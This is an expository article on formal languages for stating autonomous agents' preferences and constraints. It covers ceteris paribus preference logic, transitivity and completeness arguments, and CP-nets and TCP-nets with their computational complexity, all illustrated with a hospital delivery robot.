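# Representing the preferences and constraints of autonomous agents in formal languages

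## What a formal language for an agent's choices must express

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses actions on someone's behalf, such as a program that books flights for a traveller or a Mars rover that decides what to photograph. Since nobody approves each step, the people it serves have to state beforehand what they want, what they require or forbid, and which demands take priority when they conflict. Formal languages are notations for such statements, exact enough for a machine to apply. Preference logics and conditional preference networks rank the possible results. Constraint systems mark some results as unacceptable, deontic logic expresses duties and permissions, temporal logics describe sequences of events, and systems of prioritized rules determine which rule prevails when two conflict.

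Early artificial intelligence programs worked from a goal that the machine either reaches or misses. In their tutorial *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak argue that goals are too crude for most practical work, because people seldom know what is achievable. They ask for too much and get nothing, or ask for too little and get a worse result than the machine could have achieved. Someone at a screen can revise the goal and try again, but the owner of an agent on Mars has to tell it in advance how the possible results compare, so that it can pick the best one within reach.

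### A hospital robot with eight outcomes

Delivery robots carry samples, meals and medicines through hospitals, as the survey *From Screens to Scenes* (2025) describes. They work among people and under hospital rules, such as Danbury Hospital's rule on priority access to a service elevator. According to *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), a robot that travels by itself may still need staff to load it, confirm receipt or rescue a failed trip. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) cites a study in which Mutlu and Forlizzi found that one hospital unit welcomed a robot that another resented, depending on the workload and on how much the robot interrupted work.

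A much simplified robot of this kind brings medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. It takes either a service tunnel or the ward corridor, drives fast or slowly, and either gives the nurse notice of its arrival or does not. An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out after the agent acts, with one value for each variable that matters. Here there are three variables with two values each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. "Tunnel, slow, notice" is an outcome, but "tunnel, slow" is incomplete because it leaves out whether the robot gives notice.

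### What makes a language formal

An English instruction to this robot can be ambiguous because of its grammar alone. "Use the tunnel and go slowly or notify the nurse" has two readings. On the first, a robot that races along the ward corridor has complied as long as it notified the nurse. On the second, it must use the tunnel and either go slowly or notify the nurse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) discusses the same ambiguity in the sentence "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy". Formal languages remove this ambiguity with parentheses. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the first reading is (tunnel ∧ slow) ∨ notice and the second is tunnel ∧ (slow ∨ notice).

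Besides a grammar, a formal language for an agent needs a semantics, which fixes what each sentence means, and a deductive system, which is a procedure for drawing conclusions. For example, the grammar admits ¬(ward ∧ fast) as a sentence, where ¬ stands for "not". The semantics makes it true in six of the eight outcomes, all but the two in which the robot drives fast along the ward corridor. If the robot takes the ward corridor, the deductive system yields ¬fast, so the robot has to drive slowly. Logicians want such a system to be sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. With an unsound system, the robot could derive that a forbidden trip is allowed. Logicians also want the system to be complete, meaning that it can derive everything that follows from the premises.

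A sentence is harder to interpret when it expresses a preference. "The tunnel is better than the ward corridor" might mean that every outcome with the tunnel beats every outcome with the ward corridor, which settles 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons. It might also mean that the tunnel is better *ceteris paribus*, all else being equal, which settles only the four comparisons between outcomes that agree on speed and notice. Or it might concern typical trips, in which case someone has to say what is typical. Brafman and Domshlak, who discuss these readings using a remark about minivans, consider the *ceteris paribus* reading the most conservative and so the least likely to produce unwarranted conclusions, though in this example it leaves the other 12 comparisons undecided.

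### Five statements about the robot

Suppose the hospital starts with that preference for the tunnel, all else being equal. It adds that the robot must never drive fast in the ward corridor. Whenever the robot uses that corridor, it ought to notify the nurse. The ward also has a rule against messaging a nurse who is handing out medication, and this rule overrides the duty to notify when the two conflict. A sensor at the tunnel entrance reports an obstruction, but it has raised false alarms before.

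The preference only compares outcomes, so a robot that finds the tunnel closed can take the corridor without violating it. The ban on fast driving in the corridor is a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable option must satisfy, so it rules out two outcomes before the robot compares the rest. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) distinguish, for autonomous agents in general, between constraints, which restrict the feasible scenarios, and preferences, which express desires, costs or degrees of satisfaction.

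The duty to give notice is an obligation, a kind of norm. The robot is still able to make a slow trip through the ward without notice, but doing so counts as a violation, which can have its own consequences, such as a duty to report it.

| Outcome | Ban on fast driving in the ward | Duty to give notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, fast, notice | kept | does not apply |
| Tunnel, fast, no notice | kept | does not apply |
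| Tunnel, slow, notice | kept | does not apply |
| Tunnel, slow, no notice | kept | does not apply |
| Ward, fast, notice | broken | fulfilled |
| Ward, fast, no notice | broken | violated |
| Ward, slow, notice | kept | fulfilled |
| Ward, slow, no notice | kept | violated |

The priority has no column in the table because it ranks two rules, not two outcomes. It has no effect until a nurse is handing out medication and the robot is in the corridor. The sensor report is evidence about the world, not anyone's wish, and it may be false. It can change which route is sensible without changing what the hospital wants.

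A robot misbehaves when its programmer mixes up these categories. Suppose the programmer writes the duty to give notice as a hard constraint, and the messaging system fails while the tunnel is impassable. No acceptable outcome remains, so the robot stands still with the medicine on board. If the programmer writes the duty as a preference instead, the robot may skip the notice whenever a small convenience outweighs it, and its records will show no violation.

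### Better, equally good, or not compared

A preference relation orders outcomes as "at least as good as", for which logicians write ⪰. Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004), in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, require two properties of it. It is reflexive: every outcome is at least as good as itself. It is also transitive: if *a* ⪰ *b* and *b* ⪰ *c*, then *a* ⪰ *c*. They do not require it to be complete, so there may be pairs for which neither *a* ⪰ *b* nor *b* ⪰ *a* holds. For any two different outcomes this leaves four possibilities, as Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, spell out:

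- *a* is strictly better, if *a* ⪰ *b* holds and *b* ⪰ *a* does not;
- *b* is strictly better, in the reverse case;
- the two are equally good (indifference), if both hold;
- the two are incomparable, if neither holds.

Indifference is a judgement that two options are equally good, whereas incomparability means only that the relation contains no judgement on the pair. The difference shows when one option improves slightly. Suppose the hospital is indifferent between "ward, slow, notice" and "tunnel, fast, no notice", and prefers the tunnel to the ward, all else being equal. Then "tunnel, slow, notice" beats "ward, slow, notice", and by transitivity it also beats "tunnel, fast, no notice". This last preference does not follow if the hospital has never compared the original two options, so an agent that treats every missing comparison as a tie will derive preferences that nobody holds.

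Missing comparisons are normal. Eight outcomes form 28 pairs, and the hospital's one preference settles only four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps by whether anyone could fill them. Sometimes a complete ranking exists, and a little reflection or questioning would reveal it. In other cases, the ranking could be completed in several ways, and nothing yet decides between them. Some gaps may be impossible to fill, as when a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. It makes sense for the robot to ask the ward manager about a gap that reflection can close, but not to keep interrupting with questions about one that nobody can close.

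Transitivity is more controversial than it looks. The encyclopedia gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them. Transitivity then implies that the unsweetened cup is as good as the one with 999 grains, but the drinker disagrees. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which a collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap and can keep going round the cycle until the money runs out. The argument assumes, among other things, that a preferred swap is always worth paying some sum of money for. The designer of an agent also has a practical reason to insist on transitivity, because an agent whose strict preferences among three options form a cycle has no best choice from those three.

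### Why nobody can list every outcome

With eight outcomes, the hospital could write out a ranking, though Lang, in *Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote*, quotes a warning that voters find the task burdensome once there are more than eight or so combinations. Each further yes-or-no question about the delivery, such as whether the medicine needs cooling or whether the patient is asleep, doubles the number of outcomes, so *n* such variables give 2ⁿ outcomes. Ten variables give 1,024, which Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, already consider too many to ask of a voter. Thirty give 1,073,741,824, which would take a person 34 years to get through at one outcome per second, day and night.

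A short description can replace only part of the list. Suppose the hospital states one *ceteris paribus* preference, of the form "yes is better than no", for each of thirty variables. By transitivity, one outcome is then preferred to another whenever it is at least as good on every variable and better on at least one. The thirty sentences settle 3³⁰ − 2³⁰ comparisons, about 206 trillion, but that is only about one in 2,800 of the possible pairs among roughly a billion outcomes. Every other pair involves a trade-off, with one outcome better on some variables and worse on others, and the thirty sentences don't determine which outcome is preferred.

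### How to judge a language

Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues say that a designer should look for a language that is expressive and succinct, requires little computation, makes a person's preferences easy to encode, and closely resembles the way people think.

Expressive power is the range of preference relations that a language can state. A numerical score for each outcome, for example, cannot express incomparability, because given any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Additive scores, which sum a separate number for each variable, can express even less. Suppose the nurse welcomes notice when the robot comes through the ward and finds it a nuisance when the robot uses the tunnel. No additive score can capture this, since the number for "notice" would have to be both higher and lower than the number for "no notice". Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang, in *Expressive Power of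 Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, prove that weights on single variables and their negations yield exactly the additive scores, while weights on arbitrary "and" combinations yield every possible score. Giving "notice" a weight of −1 and "ward ∧ notice" a weight of +2 expresses the nurse's preference.

Compactness, which these papers call succinctness, concerns how much one has to write to express a preference. One language is at least as compact as another if it can restate anything the other expresses with at most a polynomial increase in length. Chevaleyre and colleagues use languages for auction bids to show that compactness can conflict with expressive power. In the XOR language, at most one of a bidder's bids can be accepted, and bidders can state any valuation in which extra goods never lower the value. But a bidder who values each of thirty items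 at a dollar, and any bundle at the sum of its items, must bid on every bundle, which takes over a billion bids. The OR language, which adds separate bids together, needs only thirty, but it cannot express that the whole set is worth less than the sum of its parts.

How hard the computation is depends on the question as well as the language. An agent may need to find an outcome that no other outcome beats, compare two given outcomes, or check that all the unbeaten outcomes have some property. With an additive score over *n* yes-or-no variables, it can find the best outcome in *n* steps by choosing the better value of each variable in turn. With an unstructured table, it would have to search through 2ⁿ entries. Fargier and Mengin study a language of conditional preference statements that can express any preference relation, but many questions about it are PSPACE-hard. Such questions are at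 least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known method answers them quickly in all cases. Conditional preference networks (CP-nets), which attach to each variable a small table of preferences given the values of other variables, give up some of that expressive power for speed. Another remedy is to compile the statements in advance, as a hospital could do overnight, into a form that may be much larger but gives fast answers.

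Ease of stating and checking is the hardest of these properties to measure, but without it, what people write in a language will be full of mistakes, however well the language does on the others. Brafman and Domshlak observe that people readily say they like vanilla but hardly ever say it is worth $5.20 to them. They expect shoppers to tolerate very little formality, and people configuring a system they care about, such as a hospital's engineers, to tolerate more. The overview *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation* stresses that people are also prone to biases in their decisions, so what they state may not be what they would want on reflection. It helps if a nurse can read a rule back and object to it. The rule's words must still be translated into terms the machine can apply. Greene and colleagues point out that a rule as simple as "don't lie" contains no description of machine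 movements, and the same is true of "never drive fast in the ward corridor" until someone decides how many metres per second count as fast.

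## What it means to prefer one thing to another

People usually compare features, as in "the tunnel is better than the ward corridor", but the robot chooses between whole outcomes. Hansson (2001), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife, when they needed a table for their living room, that "a round table is better than a square one". He meant that a round table would be better than a square one that was otherwise much the same, not that any round table would be better than any square one, whatever its height or price. The robot lacks this shared understanding, so its language needs a rule that turns a comparison of features into comparisons of outcomes.

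### Four readings of one sentence

To keep the lists short, suppose that the robot always drives slowly. That leaves four outcomes: either route, with or without notice. Following the definitions of da Silva Neves and Kaci, in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, the sentence about the tunnel has four readings:

- strong: every tunnel outcome beats every ward outcome;
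- *ceteris paribus*: every tunnel outcome beats the ward outcome that agrees with it on everything else, here on notice;
- optimistic: some tunnel outcome beats every ward outcome, so in a complete ranking the best tunnel outcome beats the best ward outcome;
- pessimistic: some ward outcome loses to every tunnel outcome, so in a complete ranking the worst ward outcome is below the worst tunnel outcome.

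Four imaginary managers rank the outcomes differently. In the table, "tunnel" and "ward" without "+ notice" stand for trips without notice.

| Manager and ranking, best to worst | Strong | *Ceteris paribus* | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler: tunnel + notice, tunnel, ward + notice, ward | true | true | true | true |
| Brandt: tunnel + notice, ward + notice, tunnel, ward | false | true | true | true |
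| Costa: tunnel + notice, ward + notice, ward, tunnel | false | false | true | false |
| Dorn: ward + notice, tunnel + notice, tunnel, ward | false | false | false | true |

Brandt cares more about whether the robot's arrival is announced than about which route it takes. Costa worries that a robot arriving unannounced through the tunnel will stand unseen behind a service door. Dorn likes nurses to take the medicine from an expected robot as it passes, but considers an unexpected robot in the corridor the worst nuisance.

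The choice of reading can affect where the medicine ends up. Costa, thinking of the best trip, may sincerely tell the robot that the tunnel is better. If the robot applies the *ceteris paribus* reading and the messaging system then fails, the robot takes the tunnel and waits behind the door, which is Costa's worst outcome.

The strong reading has a different defect. It makes it hard to add a second preference without contradicting the first. Suppose the hospital adds that notice is better than no notice. The two sentences then contradict each other, because the first ranks "tunnel, no notice" above "ward, notice" and the second ranks it below. On the *ceteris paribus* reading both can be true, as they are for Brandt.

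Da Silva Neves and Kaci also tested which reading fits people best. Thirty first-year psychology students ranked eight menus and compared them in pairs. The researchers extracted short statements such as "meat is better than fish" from each student's answers, rebuilt a ranking from these under each reading, and compared it with the student's own. The optimistic and pessimistic readings always gave a consistent result, but the strong reading failed to do so in 10% of cases and the *ceteris paribus* reading in 36.6%. The 36.6% figure does not fit the paper's definitions, since any ranking that satisfies a set of statements on the strong reading also satisfies them on the *ceteris paribus* reading. The four readings did about equally well over the students' whole rankings, with mean distances between 2.44 and 2.54. The experiment therefore gives little reason to abandon the *ceteris paribus*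 reading.

### "All else being equal" from 1957 to 1996

This reading grew out of attempts to write down the laws of the word "better". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the field to Sören Halldén's book *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957), which added symbols for "better" and "equally good" to ordinary propositional logic. One of Halldén's laws concerns features that can occur together. "Notice is better than the tunnel" is puzzling, because some trips have both. The law sets those trips aside:

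p > q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) > (q ∧ ¬p)

The sentence then compares ward trips that have notice to tunnel trips that don't. This also means that if p is better than q, the absence of q is better than the absence of p, because both sentences expand into the same comparison.

Georg Henrik von Wright kept this law in *The Logic of Preference* (1963) and added another, known as amplification. For any separate fact r that p and q do not mention,

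p > q ↔ ((p ∧ r) > (q ∧ r)) ∧ ((p ∧ ¬r) > (q ∧ ¬r))

Someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella must therefore prefer the raincoat both when the two options include boots and when neither does. The law doesn't cover the choice between an umbrella with boots and a raincoat without them, where the same person may well choose the umbrella. The law works only if r is a separate fact. If p replaces r, the last part requires "p and not p", which no outcome can satisfy, to be better than something.

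Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, warn against confusing "all else being equal" with "all else being normal". A diner who prefers red wine to white, except with fish, has a preference that holds under normal conditions. The equality reading would imply that the diner prefers red with fish too. A robot that applies this reading to a preference with unstated exceptions will act on the preference even in the cases the speaker meant to exclude.

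Von Wright gave rules for rewriting preference sentences but did not explain what makes such a sentence true. Doyle and Wellman did so in 1994 by dividing outcomes into classes whose members agree on everything except what the preference is about, and comparing outcomes only within a class. CP-nets use the same principle.

But sometimes no two alternatives are equal in all other respects. If the tunnel always takes longer and arrival time is one of the variables, no tunnel trip matches a ward trip in everything but the route. The strict reading then makes both "the tunnel is better" and "the ward is better" true, because neither has a counterexample. In *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson gives a more flexible definition that replaces complete possible worlds with alternatives described by their answers to the same limited list of questions, like the robot's outcomes. A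 function selects the pairs of alternatives that are relevant to comparing p with q, and p is at least as good as q if the p-alternative is at least as good in every selected pair. According to a review of the article, Hansson suggests basing the selection on similarity. The hospital could then compare each tunnel trip with the ward trips that differ from it least, even if those arrive a few minutes earlier.

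### A modal logic of betterness

Modal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for what is true at other possibilities. In the system of van Benthem and colleagues, the possibilities stand in a reflexive and transitive relation of betterness, and the main operator, written here as ◇, looks upwards along it:

◇φ is true at outcome *w* exactly when there is an outcome *v* such that *v* ⪰ *w* and φ is true at *v*.

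In Brandt's ranking, "◇ward" is true at "tunnel, no notice" because "ward, notice" is better. A second operator, A, means "at every outcome", so A(ward → ◇tunnel) means that for every ward outcome there is a tunnel outcome at least as good. Like the optimistic reading, this formula is true for Adler, Brandt and Costa and false for Dorn.

For *ceteris paribus* preferences, the operator takes a list Γ of facts to hold constant. ◇_Γ φ is true at *w* when some outcome at least as good as *w* agrees with *w* on everything in Γ and makes φ true. "The tunnel is better, all else being equal" becomes A(tunnel → ¬◇_{notice} ward), which means that no ward outcome is at least as good as a tunnel outcome with the same value for notice. This translation assumes a complete ranking. If the ranking has gaps, the formula can also be true because the two outcomes are incomparable, in which case the tunnel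 outcome is not better.

With a fixed list Γ, a preference distributes over "or". If flying is better than taking a bus or a train, then it is better than taking a bus and better than taking a train. This is because, if no flying outcome has a bus-or-train counterpart that is at least as good, none has such a bus counterpart or such a train counterpart.

A preference can stop holding when detail is added to the worse option. Suppose Brandt prefers the tunnel to the ward corridor, all else being equal. It doesn't follow that Brandt prefers the tunnel to the ward corridor with notice, because the second statement mentions notice and so no longer holds it constant. The comparison now includes the tunnel without notice against the ward corridor with notice, and Brandt prefers the corridor in that case. Van Benthem and colleagues show that transitivity can fail for a similar reason, when the statements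 in a chain hold different things constant. An agent that chains such preferences together has to keep track of what each one holds constant.

### Must a rational agent rank everything?

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, assumes preferences that are both complete and transitive. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defends both as requirements of rationality. The argument against cycles, which the stamp collector illustrated, has these steps:

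1. An agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. It accepts any swap for something it prefers, and will pay a small sum for at least one of them.
3. Starting with A, it swaps A for C, C for B and, for a fee, B for A.
4. It now has A and less money, though it could have kept A and all its money.
5. Rational preferences do not lead an agent to a result that is worse, by those same preferences, than one it could have had.
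6. So cyclic preferences are irrational.

One objection is that an agent that foresees the whole sequence will refuse the first swap. Gustafsson has versions of the pump for such agents, but they also assume that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on what the agent turned down before. The online essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* highlights this assumption.

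Even if the money pump argument works, it does not fully establish transitivity. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that it covers only cycles of strict preference. The drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring cups of coffee, but not between the first and the last, has no cycle of that kind. In 2010 Gustafsson tried to extend the argument to these cases by replacing the three options with lotteries.

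Preferences can form a cycle even when no one has explicitly stated one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 is preferred to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, which completes the cycle. The other balls are equally attractive in each comparison. A robot can produce the same cycle if it compares three routes by time, noise and battery use and ignores small differences.

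An argument for completeness need not involve money. Suppose the hospital prefers a slow tunnel trip without notice to a fast tunnel trip without notice, but has not compared either with a slow ward trip with notice.

1. An agent may choose either of two options that its preferences leave uncompared.
2. Its earlier choices make no difference to what it may choose now.
3. So the robot may give up the slow tunnel trip for the ward trip, and then the ward trip for the fast tunnel trip.
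4. It ends with the fast tunnel trip, although it could have kept the slow one, which the hospital prefers.
5. Rational preferences do not permit this, so they have no such gaps.

Filling the gap in the robot's preferences would block one of the swaps. If the robot ranked the ward trip and the slow tunnel trip as equally good, for instance, it would prefer the ward trip to the fast tunnel trip and refuse that swap.

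Defenders of incomplete preferences can reject the premise about earlier choices. A robot could keep a record of the options it has given up and refuse anything worse than one of them. Having given up the slow tunnel trip, it would refuse the fast one without ranking the ward trip. The robot would need a reliable memory, since a restart that wiped the record would expose it to the same trap.

Comparing options also takes effort. A person who knows that she likes A best of five objects does not need to rank the other four. In *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, Hansson argues that a single decision requires much weaker conditions than completeness and transitivity, and that an agent should avoid spending excessive effort on comparisons.

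The case against cycles is stronger than the case against gaps, because a record of past choices cannot give an agent with a cycle a best option. An agent with gaps but no cycles can act without ranking every pair of options, because any finite set contains at least one option that it ranks below no other.

### Preferences derived from values and beliefs

Von Wright distinguished preferences that rest on reasons from those that rest on liking alone. One person might prefer claret to hock (a white wine) for her health, while another just likes the taste better. If a preference rests on reasons, a designer can state them and let the agent work out the ranking.

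*A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini, 2021) defines an agent's preferences in terms of its values, which are states of affairs that it considers worth achieving. Among the outcomes that the agent considers possible, *v* is at least as good as *w* exactly when *v* satisfies every value that *w* satisfies. In Lorini's example, an obstacle blocks the charging station of two robots. Each robot has two values: to keep its battery charged, and not to exploit the other by leaving it to clear the obstacle alone. In any outcome that satisfies both of the first robot's values, someone has cleared the obstacle, but not the second robot alone, so the first robot must have helped. The same holds for the second robot, so if each robot's two values can be satisfied together, neither can rationally choose to stand aside.

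This definition also explains why some outcomes can't be ranked against each other. A charged battery gained by exploitation satisfies one value, and a flat battery without exploitation satisfies the other, so the two outcomes are incomparable. Counting the satisfied values would make the ranking complete, but Lorini notes that this works only if all values have the same weight.

When an agent acquires a new value, the logic deletes every judgement that an outcome without that value is at least as good as one with it. If the two outcomes were tied, the agent now strictly prefers the one with the value. If the agent had strictly preferred the one without it, the two become incomparable.

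*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) instead uses values as a filter. The agent gives each value a weight, which serves as a minimum standard, and accepts a proposition only if it meets the standard for every value. If the agent requires 1 on the first value and 2 on the second, it rejects a proposition that scores 2 on the first and 1 on the second, because a surplus on one value cannot make up for a shortfall on another.

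An agent's preferences can depend on its beliefs, because it may not know which options have the properties it cares about. Liu (2013) presents an approach in *New Logical Perspectives on Ceteris Paribus Preference* in which preferences follow from an ordered list of such properties. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on preference logic, Alice is looking for an apartment and considers price more important than neighbourhood. She believes that one apartment is cheap but in a bad area, and that another is in a good area, but she doesn't know the second one's price. She prefers the first. When she learns that the second is cheap too, she prefers the second, although her priorities haven't changed. An agent that had stored only its original ranking of the apartments would still choose the first.

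## Compact languages for conditional preferences

The hospital wants its robot to drive fast in the service tunnel and slowly in the ward corridor, so it cannot rank the two speeds without mentioning the route. A conditional preference network (CP-net) stores preferences of this kind in small tables, one for each variable, and every entry holds *ceteris paribus*. As Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) explain in *CP-nets*, a person builds one in three steps:

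1. List the variables and their possible values.
2. For each variable, name its parents, which are the other variables that affect which of its values is better. Draw an arrow from each parent to the variable.
3. For every combination of the parents' values, rank the values of the variable.

The robot's network has a single arrow, from route to speed. The sign ≻ means "is strictly better than".

| Variable | Parent | Preference |
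|---|---|---|
| Route | none | tunnel ≻ ward |
| Speed | route | in the tunnel: fast ≻ slow; in the ward: slow ≻ fast |
| Notice | none | notice ≻ no notice |

A CP-net ranks a variable's values once for each combination of its parents' values, so a variable with two yes-or-no parents needs four rankings. With thirty yes-or-no variables and at most two parents for each, 120 rankings are enough to describe preferences over about a billion outcomes. But each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the length of a variable's table, so a CP-net stays small only if few variables affect each preference.

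### What follows from the tables

Leave notice aside for a moment. "Tunnel, fast" beats "tunnel, slow" because fast is better in the tunnel. "Tunnel, slow" beats "ward, slow" because the tunnel is better when the speed is the same. "Ward, slow" beats "ward, fast" because slow is better in the ward. By transitivity, the order is:

tunnel, fast ≻ tunnel, slow ≻ ward, slow ≻ ward, fast

A tunnel trip at the wrong speed ranks above a ward trip at the right one, even though the hospital never said that the right route matters more than the right speed. Boutilier and colleagues show that in every CP-net, violating a parent's preference is worse than violating the preference of one of its children. However, violating two or more preferences further down may be incomparable with violating a single one higher up.

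An arrow therefore represents more than a dependence. Suppose the hospital were indifferent between the routes but kept its two preferences about speed. Then "tunnel, fast" would beat "tunnel, slow", which would tie with "ward, slow", which would beat "ward, fast", which would tie with "tunnel, fast". This chain is a cycle, so no ranking satisfies the tables. One remedy is to merge route and speed into a single variable with four values.

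With notice included, the tables order 12 of the 28 pairs of outcomes directly and transitivity orders another 10, which leaves six pairs incomparable. One of them is "tunnel, fast, no notice" and "tunnel, slow, notice". Adding notice is the only single change that improves the first trip, and speeding up is the only one that improves the second. Both changes lead to "tunnel, fast, notice", which is the best outcome, so no series of improvements leads from either trip to the other. Fourteen complete rankings without ties satisfy the three tables, and some place the first trip higher while others place the second higher.

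### Finding the best outcome

To find the best outcome, the robot goes through the variables from parents to children and gives each its best value, given the values it has already chosen:

1. Route has no parents, and its best value is "tunnel".
2. Given the tunnel, the best speed is "fast".
3. The best value of notice is "notice".

If the tunnel is impassable, the robot sets the route to "ward" and sets the remaining variables in the same way, which gives "ward, slow, notice". This sweep takes one step per variable. It works because each step either improves the trip or leaves it unchanged, and the steps lead to the same final trip from any starting trip.

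Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses the sweep to lay out medical records on a screen. In their example, a physician prefers to hide a CT image. The physician also prefers to show an X-ray with its regions marked when the CT image is hidden, but unmarked when the reader has zoomed in on part of the CT image. When a reader zooms in, the system treats that choice as fixed and recomputes the rest of the page, so it shows the unmarked X-ray with a summary of the physician's notes.

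The sweep can handle fixed values but not constraints that link several variables. If a weak battery rules out driving fast and sending notice on the same trip, the best remaining trips are "tunnel, fast, no notice" and "tunnel, slow, notice", the pair that the CP-net leaves incomparable.

### Proving that one outcome beats another

It can be much harder to find out whether one given outcome beats, or dominates, another. A proof is a chain of improvements that change one variable at a time. The following chain shows that "tunnel, slow, notice" dominates "ward, fast, no notice":

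1. From "ward, fast, no notice", slow down, since slow is better in the ward. This gives "ward, slow, no notice".
2. Switch to the tunnel, which gives "tunnel, slow, no notice".
3. Add notice, which gives "tunnel, slow, notice".

The order of the steps matters. A robot that switches to the tunnel first arrives at "tunnel, fast, no notice" and can no longer slow down, because slow is worse in the tunnel. It has to go back and try another order. In an acyclic network, where no path of arrows returns to its starting point, a chain of such steps exists whenever one outcome dominates another. So if the robot has tried every order without success, it has shown that there is no dominance.

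For yes-or-no variables arranged in a tree, where no variable has more than one parent, Boutilier and colleagues give a method that never has to backtrack. It changes a variable only when no variable below it can improve, so it slows the robot down before it changes the route. The number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of variables. Some proofs need that many steps, because a variable may have to switch back and forth many times.

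Reasoning with other networks is harder. In the table, NP-complete problems are among the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest of those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

| Question | Network | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best outcome? | acyclic | one step per variable |
| Does one outcome dominate another? | yes-or-no variables in a tree | quadratic |
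| The same | yes-or-no variables, a limited number of parents, no loops even if one ignores the arrows' directions | polynomial |
| The same | yes-or-no variables, at most one directed path between any two | NP-complete |
| The same | any | PSPACE-complete |
| Does any outcome dominate itself? | any | PSPACE-complete |
| Is there an outcome that no other dominates? | any | NP-complete |

Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) prove the two PSPACE results in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*. An entry in a preference table resembles an action in a plan, with the parents' values as its precondition and the improved value as its effect. Testing dominance then means checking whether some plan leads from the worse outcome to the better one. Goldsmith and colleagues also translate planning problems into CP-nets, so a fast general test for dominance would also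 be a fast general method for planning. Boutilier and colleagues left open how hard dominance is for acyclic networks in general.

A robot that only has to pick a trip from a short list can avoid these difficulties. To compare two trips, it looks at the variables on which they differ but whose ancestors all have the same values in both. If one trip has the better value on all of these variables, the robot places it first. If each trip is better on some of them, the comparison leaves their order open. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a list sorted in this way never contradicts an acyclic CP-net, so no other trip on the list dominates the one at the top. With *n* variables and *m* trips, the comparisons take about *n* × *m*² steps.

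Every acyclic CP-net is consistent, which means that no outcome dominates itself, but a cyclic one may be inconsistent. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat with red wine and fish with white, and who also prefers red wine with meat and white with fish. The arrows between food and wine form a cycle, but the preferences are consistent. The hospital's preferences would be inconsistent if it preferred notice when the robot is fast and no notice when it is slow, but preferred slow when there is notice and fast when there is none. Improvements would then lead from "fast, notice" to "slow, notice", then to "slow, no notice", then to "fast, no notice" and back to the start, so for every trip there would be another that the hospital prefers.

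### Trade-offs and relative importance

The weak battery forces a choice between speed and notice, and the hospital may well know which it would rather give up. It can't express this in a CP-net, because each table compares values of one variable while everything else stays the same. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) adds statements that one variable is more important than another, and calls the result a TCP-net, for "tradeoffs-enhanced". If X is more important than Y, then of any two outcomes that differ only in X and Y, the one with the better value of X is preferred.

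If speed matters more than notice, "tunnel, fast, no notice" beats "tunnel, slow, notice". Together with transitivity, this statement settles five of the six open pairs. The sixth, "tunnel, slow, no notice" against "ward, slow, notice", depends on whether the route matters more than notice.

Importance can also depend on circumstances. In an example by Brafman and colleagues, a traveller is flying from Israel to the United States. On a British Airways night flight, the traveller cares more about flying direct than about getting a cheap seat, but on the airline's day flights, a business-class seat matters more than having a stopover. A TCP-net stores such statements in an additional table. The net is certain to be consistent if its arrows, including those for importance, form no cycle under any combination of the circumstances on which importance depends.

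These statements are coarse when a variable has many values. If departure time is more important than airline, then the slightest improvement in departure time justifies switching from the best airline to the worst. A traveller who would switch only among her three favourite airlines to get a better time has to merge the two variables and rank their combinations, which makes the table longer. TCP-nets also compare the importance of only two variables at a time, because Brafman and colleagues doubt that statements about more than two come naturally to people.

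Conditional preference theories, which Nic Wilson introduced in 2004, relax the "all else being equal" condition by letting each statement list variables whose values do not matter. "The tunnel is better than the ward, whatever happens to notice" compares trips at the same speed even if only one has notice, so it orders the sixth pair. If the list also includes speed, every tunnel trip is better than every ward trip, which is the strong reading of "the tunnel is better". A CP-net is the special case in which all the lists are empty, as *Logical Conditional Preference Theories* (2015) notes. Conditional preference theories can also express everything that a TCP-net can, with at most a polynomial increase in length.

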